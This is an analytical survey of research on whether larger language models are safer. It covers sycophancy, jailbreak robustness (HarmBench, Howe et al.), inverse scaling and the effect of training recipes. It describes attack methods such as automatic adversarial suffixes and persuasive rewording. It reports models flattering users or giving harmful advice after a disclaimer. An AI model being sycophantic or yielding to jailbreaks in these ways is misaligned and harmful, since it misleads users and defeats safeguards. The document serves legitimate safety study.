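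Three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and later evidence is mixed. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of released models, found no correlation between size and robustness within model families.

### Sycophancy in three companies' models

Later in 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which tested for sycophancy among other behaviours. Sycophancy here means agreeing with whatever view the user has stated. Each question began with a short biography of the user, for example a language researcher who thinks the field is making good progress, and the user then asked whether the assistant agreed with a claim on that subject. A model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about half the time.

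In experiments by Perez and colleagues, larger models, up to 52B parameters, matched the user's view much more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the trend appeared even without RLHF. They suggested that base models learn this from the internet, where people often talk to others who share their views.

The result surprised a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, because the prompt gives a base model little reason to expect such an agreeable assistant. Nostalgebraist put one of Anthropic's question sets to OpenAI's models, first in a quick run with 200 to 400 questions per model and then more carefully in 2023. The first run gave these results:

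| OpenAI model | Training | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie (smaller) | base | 48% |
| davinci (larger) | base | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 (larger) | base | 57% |
| text-davinci-001 (larger) | tuned on highly rated answers | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 (larger) | tuned on highly rated answers | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 (larger) | tuned with reinforcement learning | 93% |

The base models stayed near 50% at every size, while two of the tuned models were above 90%. The type of tuning doesn't explain the pattern either, since text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 differ by 35 points even though OpenAI describes their tuning as the same type.

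Readers proposed several explanations for the disagreement with Anthropic's results. Perez asked whether it came from averaging probabilities instead of counting the questions on which the agreeable answer was more likely, but both methods gave similar results. Another reader noticed a difference in the prompt's wording, but fixing it only moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and a newer base model from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to explain the disagreement.

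A third suggestion was that Anthropic's model with "zero RLHF steps" was not a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model already trained to imitate a polite, helpful assistant, and such a model might well agree with users. Perez replied that the paper had used no such step. If that is right, the two companies' base models did behave differently, and nobody has explained why. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic never released the models.

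Google's models behaved more like Anthropic's. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tested the PaLM family on three of Anthropic's question sets. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning the 8B model raised it by 26.0%, more than the nearly eightfold increase in size from 8B to 62B.

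Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's view. If so, part of the trend reflects capability. A small model that can't connect the biography to the question will score about 50%, and the same score from a large model could mean that it understood the user's view and ignored it. But ability can't be the only factor, because OpenAI's davinci (the 175B GPT-3) didn't agree with users, even though it was larger than the 52B and 62B models that did.

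The same questions therefore produced a rising trend at two companies and a flat one at a third. Each series is well controlled, but a researcher who had only one would have seen a clean result and no sign that it might not hold elsewhere. Holding the recipe fixed shows the effect of size under that recipe, and the effect may differ under another.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the wider disagreement about where sycophancy comes from by separating two behaviours. Every base model tested deferred to a claim in the prompt. Giving up a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every tuned one. This explains why some researchers blamed pretraining and others post-training, but not why Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed, since the tests of both companies'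 models put the user's view in the prompt. Most of the paper's experiments used 7B and 8B models, but in a smaller check on models up to 72B, a suggestion in the prompt moved the model's answer by about as much.

On factual questions, the size trend can reverse. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models from 0.3B to 32B and counted how often each dropped a correct answer when the prompt endorsed a wrong one. Larger instruct models did so less often. Among base models, the rate was roughly the same across sizes, because larger models favoured the truth more strongly before any pressure, but pressure also moved them slightly further. The models come from six released families, whose developers may not have tuned every size alike. Still, as with Ganguli and colleagues' RLHF models, size made the clearest difference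 after post-training.

### Pythia and repeated training runs

Most early series belonged to companies, so other researchers couldn't examine the data or repeat the training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a public series designed for comparisons across size. They trained eight models, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each at different points in training. They also trained a second set of all eight sizes on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed.

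For consistency, the team made some choices that they expected to hurt the smaller models, but the models still performed about as well as others of their size. Some training conditions still vary with size. The learning rate is about eight times higher for the 70M model than for the 12B one, because small networks usually tolerate larger steps. All the models train on the same text, so the 70M model gets about 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the 12B model.

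Even in this series, size can be measured in more than one way. Much of a very small model consists of tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Without these tables, the 70M model has 19M parameters and the 12B model has 11.3B. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, and about 600 times without the tables, which is the count Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

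Pythia also showed that the same text can affect small and large models differently. About 45% of the way through training, accuracy in models with 2.8B or more parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. This mostly didn't happen in the smaller models, although they were trained on the same text. Two developers who make the same change to their data could therefore see different effects if one trains small models and the other trains large ones.

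The original Pythia has only one training run per size, so it can't show how much of any difference comes from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more models at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, changing only the seed. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size.

Overall accuracy was quite stable. Larger models beat smaller ones consistently, except on tasks so hard that every model was guessing. But models with equal accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

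$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often two models give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is how often they would by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, *p*ₑ is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means *p*ₒ is 0.625. Two models of the same size, trained in the same way on the same text, would then give different answers to nearly four questions in ten.

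Two of the ten runs at 410M were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in training error and unusual accuracy. Someone who had trained only one model at that size would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier, and might have attributed the result to size. Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this variation reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias, but either way it is a problem for a study that measures bias with one model per size.

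Differences between seeds are smaller in probabilities than in final answers. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that base models give to individual words. In their own models, of 130M to 169M parameters, these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from early in training, even between different network designs. This is compatible with a κ of 0.5, because a multiple-choice test records only the top answer, which a tiny shift in probability can change when two options are close. The same is probably true of refusals, since a model near the borderline may refuse under one seed and comply under another.

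Few studies repeat runs at larger sizes because training larger models takes so much compute. All fifty of these runs together took a little over half the compute of the single 12B run, by the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

### Robustness with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used Pythia to study a safety property, measuring how well models of different sizes withstand adversarial attacks. These attacks are inputs deliberately altered to make a model go wrong.

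Pythia consists of base models, which do not refuse consistently, so Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers. They gave each model a new output layer that chooses between two answers, and trained every size on 20,000 examples per task. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and picking out harmless replies. With the smaller output layer, the classifiers range from 7.6M to 11.6B parameters. The team repeated four of the tasks with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B. Its main comparison of classifiers across sizes used at least three seeds. The team also tested Qwen2.5's instruct versions on harmful requests.

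Some of the classification tasks were easy enough for even tiny models to do well. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of the spam examples correctly, and the largest at least 99%. Differences under attack on that task therefore mostly reflect robustness rather than ability to do the task.

Howe and colleagues also measured attack success only on examples that a model had handled correctly before the attack. Without any attack, the 0.5B Qwen model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the 14B model refused 98.1%. If the score had covered all requests, an attack that had no effect would have appeared to succeed 44.4% of the time against the small model and 1.9% of the time against the large one. The small model would have looked far less robust because it already complied with many of the requests without being attacked.

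This scoring tests each size on a different set of requests. The 55.6% that the small model refuses are probably the most obviously harmful, while the large model's set includes subtler cases, where refusals may be easier to overturn. De Marez and colleagues deal with the same problem by comparing two models only on questions that both answered correctly without pressure. This is fairer, but it leaves out the harder questions that only the larger model could answer.

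Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7B model than against one about a fiftieth its size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. The Qwen2.5 classifiers benefited somewhat from size on two tasks but not on spam.

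The differences between sizes were generally smaller in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen models cover a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also played a role. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, about sixty times as many as Pythia, and larger models had generated much of that text.

On harmful requests, Qwen2.5's instruct models became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the classifiers had not received. But Alibaba, which did that training, hasn't fully described it. If it tuned the 14B model more thoroughly than the 0.5B one, the effect of the extra tuning would look like an effect of size.

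The researchers could control safety training for the classifiers. They used adversarial training, in which they attacked each model, trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples, and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But they needed more compute in total, because a larger model does more arithmetic per example. Whether larger models are easier to make robust therefore depends on whether examples or compute is scarcer. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust throughout training, but the gap didn't widen. They were also more robust to attacks slightly different from those in their training, although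 no size was reliably robust to very different ones.

At every size tested, an attacker who doubled their compute gained more than a defender who doubled theirs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might have the advantage with large enough models. That suggestion extrapolates well beyond the sizes they trained, and extrapolating from small models has failed before.

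### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is when performance gets worse as models grow. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early case. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

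Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a model that imitates its training text better will more often repeat misconceptions that are common in that text. They concluded that changing the training objective was a more promising remedy than making models larger.

We can infer little about the assistants people use today from the 2021 TruthfulQA trend. Larger models later reversed the decline, and post-training can change the score a great deal without any change in size. In 2026 experiments on 7B and 8B models, Yao and colleagues found that post-training shifted accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test by up to 17 points.

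McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues then ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more cases. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), they report testing 99 submissions on model series from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some of these series were private, so contestants couldn't choose examples that exploited one company's quirks. Eleven submissions won third prizes, and none was strong enough for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize.

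McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example task | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised patterns outweigh the instructions | Repeat a sentence that contains a typo | Correcting the typo |
| The training text contains the same error | Use "if P then Q" and "not Q" to judge P | Repeating faulty human logic |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a question with "not" added | Ignoring the "not" |
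| The worked examples mislead | Decide whether a bet was worth making | Judging by the outcome instead of the odds |

On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with scale in most of the model series. That is much better evidence than a trend in one developer's models. It doesn't show that inverse scaling is common, though, because contestants searched for tasks on which larger models did worse and had to submit plots of the trend. The organisers paid people to check the answers, since a simple quiz with its true and false labels swapped would also show inverse scaling.

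Even trends that held across several companies' models could reverse at larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven winning tasks on PaLM models of up to 540B parameters. The largest used about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. As size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks and improved on one.

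They suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither task and scores about the same as guessing. A medium model does the distractor task instead of the real one and scores worse, and a large enough model does the real task. If this is right, a researcher whose largest model is medium-sized will see scores decline steadily with size and may predict that the decline will continue.

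The PaLM models don't perfectly share one training recipe, though. The smallest, at 1B parameters, was trained on only 40 billion tokens, while the compute formula implies about 780 billion for the 540B model. Part of the initial fall in scores could therefore come from more training text rather than more parameters. The recovery was also often partial, with the largest model still scoring close to the smallest or below it.

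Adding one worked example to the prompt also changed the trend on the four remaining tasks, from inverse scaling to flat or U-shaped. The model weights were the same, so inverse scaling on these tasks depended partly on how clear the task was.

The more recent *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to tasks on which the same model does worse when it reasons for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks, or about 8%. The rate was 11.3% for a set of yes-or-no reading questions and 3.9% for science and mathematics. Some questions would favour the smaller models by chance, so the true share is probably lower. The study used released models such as Llama and Qwen, which may differ in training as well as size.

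### One recipe, and often small or old models

Most of the best-controlled series differ greatly from current models. Ganguli and colleagues tested models of up to 52B parameters in 2022, and Howe and colleagues up to 14B, while the largest open models now have around a trillion. Pythia's 12B model was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as Qwen2.5 models of similar size. PaLM reached 540B parameters, but it dates from 2022. None of these series included the reasoning training that is now common, so they can't show how it changes the effect of size.

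Training every Pythia model on the same amount of text also causes a problem at the small sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped late in training at every size below 410M, and dropped most in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models that have started to get worse with larger ones that are still improving. Comparing each model at its best checkpoint would probably narrow the gap, but the models would then have seen different amounts of text.

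Developers also rarely use a single recipe for every size, because distilling a small model from a larger one, or tuning each size differently, often makes a better product. Someone choosing between the 8B and 70B versions of a released model is usually comparing two recipes as well as two sizes, so they can't learn which version is safer from a series of models trained with one recipe.

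## Size comparisons within released model families

Someone choosing between two sizes of a released model can test both. Researchers often use the same comparison to study the effect of size, giving the same safety test to small and large models from one family, such as Llama 3.1. These models share a developer and a generation, which removes two of the biggest confounders. The comparison is still weaker evidence about size than a controlled series, because models in a family differ in more than size.

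### What can differ inside a family

Models in the same family may have trained on very different amounts of text. Google's Gemma 3 technical report lists 2 trillion training tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The largest model therefore has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and trained on seven times as much text, which took about 190 times the compute. If the two behave differently, the extra text could be part of the reason.

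Distillation can make members of a family more alike. Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through a full sequence of post-training stages and trained the smaller ones mainly on the outputs of larger ones. Since distilled models tend to refuse the same requests as their teacher, a flat trend in refusal rates across such a family may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

Differences in safety tuning are harder to check because developers seldom publish how much each size received. Extra tuning for the flagship would make larger models look safer. But a developer might instead make its smallest model extra cautious because people will run it on their own devices without any other filter, which would make smaller models look safer.

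Even the architecture can differ within a family. Gemma 4 includes a dense 31B model and a 26B mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4B parameters for each token. The two have similar total parameter counts, but the dense model uses almost eight times as many parameters per token.

### Resistance to attack

The best-known comparison within families found no effect of size. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) described 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, and used 18 attack methods to try to get 33 models to carry them out. Some methods reword the request to make it more persuasive, and others search automatically for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the request.

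For the size comparison, Mazeika and colleagues looked at four of these attack methods and six model families, with models from 7B to 70B. Attack success rates varied widely between families but stayed much the same across sizes within a family. For example, one of the automatic searches succeeded 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size. Their results show that something models in a family share has a large effect, but they are weaker evidence that size has no effect. If a developer tests every model against the same safety target before release and keeps tuning the ones that fall short, the whole family will come out about equally robust, even if the small models needed twice as much tuning.

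Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were an exception, with attacks succeeding more often against the largest models. For most behaviours in HarmBench, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to comply, even if it writes a keystroke recorder with faulty code, but for copyright the output has to contain the protected text itself. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models weren't able to reproduce it.

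HarmBench's main result seems to contradict Ganguli and colleagues' finding that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but the two can both be right because they rest on different measures. The earlier trend appeared in a score for how harmful the assistant's worst reply was, while HarmBench counts only whether the model attempted the behaviour. If a larger model attempted the behaviour just as often but gave milder answers, only its harmfulness score would improve.

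Ganguli and colleagues used human attackers, while several HarmBench methods automatically tailor the attack to each model. This tailoring could cancel out an advantage that a larger model has against people. The larger assistants in the earlier study also had larger preference models, an advantage that the large models in the HarmBench families may not have had.

### One family, opposite trends

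Two studies of Google's Gemma 3 found opposite size trends. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write 1,768 new harmful requests, about half of them based on records of real incidents involving AI. Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of requests at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. With this many requests, the drop from 12B to 27B could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 1B to 12B is much too large for that.

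The trend was barely visible on older safety tests. On a leaderboard that averages nine of them, Gemma 3 scored 93.3% at 1B and 92.2% at 27B. Many models score close to the maximum on such tests, which leaves little room for differences.

In some of the answers that Deniz and colleagues read, the larger model gave a warning and then provided the harmful content in full. In one request, the user asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down so that the teammate would accept the blame for the user's error. The 27B model began with a strong disclaimer and then gave step-by-step advice, while the 1B model flatly refused.

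The other example is less clear. The request was for ways to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators wouldn't remove them. The 27B model gave several ways to get past the filters, while the 1B model gave general advice on phrasing. The 1B answer counted as safe, but it wasn't a refusal, and the model may just have lacked information about how to evade moderation.

The trend also doesn't hold for every kind of safety. In a test of whether models would reveal personal details from medical and legal documents, Gemma 3 protected the details 29.8% of the time at 1B, 23.9% at 4B, 37.5% at 12B and 25.4% at 27B, so protection neither rose nor fell consistently with size.

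There are two reasons to treat the unsafe rates with caution. Deniz and colleagues compare two judges (the models that label answers safe or unsafe), and in that comparison their main judge labels Gemma 3 27B safe on only 13.5% of requests. Their main results give 85.5%, and it is hard to see how both figures can be right. The comparison also leaves out the smaller Gemma 3 models, so it can't show whether the size trend would hold with the other judge.

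The Gemma 3 models also seem to have received a different mix of requests than the other models did. In the ethics category, every Gemma 3 percentage corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 21, while the other models' percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 66. This matters more for comparing Gemma 3 with other families than for comparing the Gemma 3 models with each other.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, found that larger Gemma 3 models did better. They wanted a way to compare models for use in Norwegian public services, where no suitable safety benchmark existed. In their method, one model plays the user for five turns, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation for the severity of any failure. The result is a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They ran every test ten times, on four sets of scenarios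 in Norwegian and three in English. These are the averages for dense models:

| | 4B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Norwegian | 23 | 42 | | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, English | 68 | 79 | | 84 |
| Gemma 3, Norwegian | 17 | | 38 | 44 |
| Gemma 3, English | 8 | | 24 | 22 |

In a separate run on 36 Norwegian scenarios, Gautam and colleagues included the 1B version of Gemma 3. Its safety score was 3.8, compared with 13.7 at 4B, 35.3 at 12B and 37.6 at 27B. The 1B model had the lowest score of the four even though it gave the fewest unsafe answers in the first study.

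The results most likely differ because the two tests measure different things. Deniz and colleagues sent requests that a model should refuse, so a model too weak to give useful help can pass. The Norwegian scenarios cover healthcare, public services and language use, where a safe reply often has to be correct and clear. A weak model will fail many of these no matter how cautious it is.

The effect of size also depended on the language, with both families gaining much more in Norwegian than in English. From 4B to 27B, Qwen3.5 gained 37 points in Norwegian but only 16 in English, where it started much higher. Gemma 3 gained 27 points in Norwegian and 14 in English, and its English score stopped rising at 12B. Gautam and colleagues describe Gemma's advantage in Norwegian over English as stable across sizes, but in their table it grows from 10 points to 22.

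The results also depend on which model plays the user. In other runs with Qwen3.5, Gautam and colleagues gave this role to GPT-5, which put more pressure on the tested models. The safety-tuned models then scored within a narrow band, and most of the differences between sizes disappeared. A Qwen3.5 model judged the results in the table, which could have favoured Qwen over Gemma but is less likely to have created an upward trend within both families.

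The same tests show how hard it is to place a mixture-of-experts model in a size trend. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3B parameters per token, scored 12 points lower than the dense 27B model on the English safety scenarios. Gautam and colleagues suggest that active parameters matter more for safety than total parameters, but active parameters alone don't explain the Norwegian results. On those scenarios the model averaged 57, close to the 27B model's 60 and far above the 23 of the dense 4B model, which uses more parameters per token.

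### Different directions in different families and generations

Deniz and colleagues found a clear rise in unsafe answers across several sizes only in the Gemma 3 family. The rate fell from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, and stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% in Qwen3.5 at every size from 4B to 122B. The Qwen rates leave almost no room for improvement, so they can't show whether larger Qwen models would do better on harder requests.

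Whether the larger model in a family is more sycophantic can also change from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy. The 350 prompts included faulty arguments, requests to approve of past misconduct and demands for praise of the user's intelligence. A Gemini model scored each reply from 1 (neutral or an appropriate refusal) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). In generation 2.5, the flagship Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 compared with 1.71. In generation 3, Pro was less sycophantic than Flash, averaging 1.46 compared with 1.53.

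The reversal doesn't hold for the prompts that caused the most sycophancy. The averages combine replies without instructions and replies under two instructions to put truth first. When users demanded praise and the model had no such instruction, Pro was still clearly more flattering than Flash in generation 3, with its two variants scoring 3.19 and 3.29 and Flash scoring 2.64.

The overall gap in generation 3 is also less than a tenth of a point, which is small compared with the differences between judges. When Keough had DeepSeek V3 score a sample of the replies, its scores were on average 0.34 points lower than those of the main judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was also one of the eight models tested, and it received the best score.

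Gemini's sizes are undisclosed, so this comparison is between product tiers. Pro is presumably larger than Flash, but outsiders don't know by how much, or whether the ratio was the same in both generations. Generation also made more difference than tier. The average for all models rose by 0.40 from generation 2.0 to 2.5, while the larger of the two gaps between Pro and Flash was 0.23.

Outside safety, too, smaller and larger models differ in different directions depending on the family. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) asked sixteen models to interpret fifteen invented psychotherapy cases and measured how far each model's text differed in meaning from the others'. The models included four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The smaller model's text differed more from the others' in the Claude and Mistral pairs,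 while the larger model's differed more in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs.

Each of these differences was too consistent across several hundred runs to be chance, so any size effect depends on the family. But some pairs test size much better than others. The Gemma pair compares the 26B mixture-of-experts model with the 31B dense model, which differ more in design than in total parameters. Vega-Barbas and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion about size from four pairs. A reading that differs from the others may be better or worse, so their measure isn't a safety score.

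### When the version changes along with the size

Some comparisons that seem to stay within a family are between models from different versions. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested three models on 300 questions about children's health. Some questions came from real patients, and others were written to imitate anxious, insistent parents. A program scored each reply from 0 to 15 by searching for certain words and phrases. Replies gained points for recommending a doctor and expressing uncertainty, and for avoiding firm diagnoses and drug doses.

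Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.36 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 9.70, a statistically significant difference. Zolfaghari presents it as evidence that a small, well-aligned model can be safer than a much larger one.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B differ in version as well as size. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 several months later, so Meta could have changed the post-training in between. The comparison can't separate the effect of the newer version from that of the larger size. If Llama 3.1 70B had also been tested, comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B would have shown the effect of choosing the larger model, and comparing it with Llama 3.3 70B would have shown the effect of the newer version.

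The reported difference also seems to come from failed connections. The service hosting the 70B model returned no answer to 24 of the 300 questions because of limits on traffic, and Zolfaghari gave each of these a score of zero. The 8B model had no failures. Leaving out the failed requests changes the 70B model's average to

$$\frac{9.70 \times 300}{276} \approx 10.54$$

which is slightly higher than the 8B model's 10.36.

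The spread of the scores supports this explanation. The standard deviation was 3.17 for the 70B model and 1.45 for the 8B model. Without the 24 zeros, the 70B model's standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and the two models' scores look very similar. Zolfaghari reports that excluding the failures left the results qualitatively unchanged, but this is hard to reconcile with the published averages. The remaining gap of 0.18 points is too small to show that the larger model is safer.

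Zolfaghari describes the zeros as a conservative choice. That is reasonable for measuring how reliably a service gives safe advice, because a parent who receives no answer hasn't been helped. But it isn't conservative in a comparison of two models when only one had failures, because the failures came from the hosting service and aren't evidence of what a 70B model would have advised.

Deniz and colleagues' Llama results are also confounded by model version. They report that an 8B Llama 3 model gave about 15% fewer unsafe answers than Llama 3.3 70B, but that the 1B and 3B models didn't continue the pattern. Meta released Llama 3.3 only at 70B, so the smaller models must come from earlier versions.

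### What a within-family trend supports

A trend within a family supports a claim about how the released models behaved on the test. Subject to the doubts about Deniz and colleagues' figures, Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe answers to their requests more often than Gemma 3 1B did. Someone choosing between those two models for similar users could reasonably consider this. They would also need to know how well each model does the job, since the Norwegian tests suggest that the 1B model could be a dangerous source of health advice.

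Comparing models within one family rules out some causes of a difference between them. For example, a difference between two Gemma 3 models can't come from Google being more or less careful than another company, or from one model belonging to a newer generation. It could still come from size, training text, distillation or the tuning of each model. To show that making a model larger makes it less safe, a study would need to separate the effect of size from the other three.

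More families help, provided that researchers look at each one before combining them. Fitting a separate line to each family's unsafe rates in Deniz and colleagues' results gives these slopes for a tenfold increase in total parameters:

| Family | Sizes | Change in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | +6.7 points |
| Qwen3.5, dense models | 4B, 9B, 27B | −0.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 120B | −3.0 points |

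The simple average across the three families is a rise of about 1 point, which doesn't describe any of them. A regression with family terms and one shared slope would have the same problem. When slopes differ this much, reporting each one with the number of models behind it is better. The GPT-OSS slope comes from only two models, so we can't tell whether the change between them was gradual.

If many families showed the same trend on the same test, size would become a more likely explanation, because one developer's training choices couldn't account for it. But developers copy each other's methods. If most of them train their small models on the outputs of large ones, that practice could produce the same trend across families.

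## Experiments that vary training while size stays fixed

Researchers train copies of one base model in different ways to find out how much its behaviour can change while its size stays fixed. The copies have the same parameter count, so any difference between them must come from training or chance. If different training can move a refusal rate by 40 points, a 5-point gap between two models that differ in both size and training is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

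### Two base models and two tuning datasets

Itzhak and colleagues wanted to know whether the human-like decision biases of instruct models come from pretraining, the tuning data or chance. They developed a method called cross-tuning, which swaps the tuning data between two models. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the data for both is public and their tuned versions showed some biases in opposite directions.

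OLMo's tuning dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and each example is a single question and answer. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2, then tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

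They scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's usually do.

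A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, which places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. If biases come from the tuning data, models tuned on the same dataset should be close together. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should be. One measure of this is the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

For each model, *a* is its average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing. Itzhak and colleagues also used two similar measures:

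| How the models are grouped | Silhouette (higher is better) | Calinski-Harabasz (higher is better) | Davies-Bouldin (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.069 | 3.285 |
| By tuning dataset | 0.028 | 1.651 | 2.648 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 2.753 | 2.036 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 2.530 | 1.850 |

K-means clustering groups models by their scores, without using any information about how they were trained. When Itzhak and colleagues ran it on longer vectors, with a score for each of 6,000 scenarios, the two groups matched the two base models with two exceptions. Models that share a base therefore resemble each other more than models that share tuning data.

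The grouping is fairly loose, though. On average, two models with different bases were about 12% further apart than two with the same base, while different tuning data made a difference of 4%. On the longer vectors, grouping by tuning dataset was also better than chance, with a silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by base model. Some biases also varied with the seed, from near zero under one to much larger under another.

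The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so the first experiment can't show that the difference between them comes from pretraining text. In a second test, Itzhak and colleagues ran the same analysis on versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. These models also grouped by base model, and size can't explain that grouping because both bases have about 7 billion parameters.

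Tuning still greatly changed the strength of the biases. On one test of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), OLMo went from 0.04 before its original tuning to −0.32 after, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. After cross-tuning, most OLMo models still scored below zero on this test and most T5 models above zero. The base model seems to have largely set the direction of the bias, which tuning then made visible.

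### How far this extends to refusal

Developers design safety tuning specifically to change refusals, whereas neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was meant to remove cognitive biases. The base model might therefore matter much less for refusals than for cognitive biases. Controlled studies of refusals usually start from base models because, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out, the alignment data behind released instruct models is undisclosed.

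In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety post-training to 75 base models with 1B parameters each. The base models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three training runs per dataset that differed only in seed. The team post-trained each base model twice with different seeds, which made 150 models, and tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

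The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the dataset's share of 12% to 70%.

The pretraining run mainly determined which prompts a model failed on. Across prompts, the failure rates of two models built on the same run correlated at 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models built on different runs with the same data, and 0.78 for models built on runs with different data. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware, the new models resembled the originals only slightly more than models from a different seed did.

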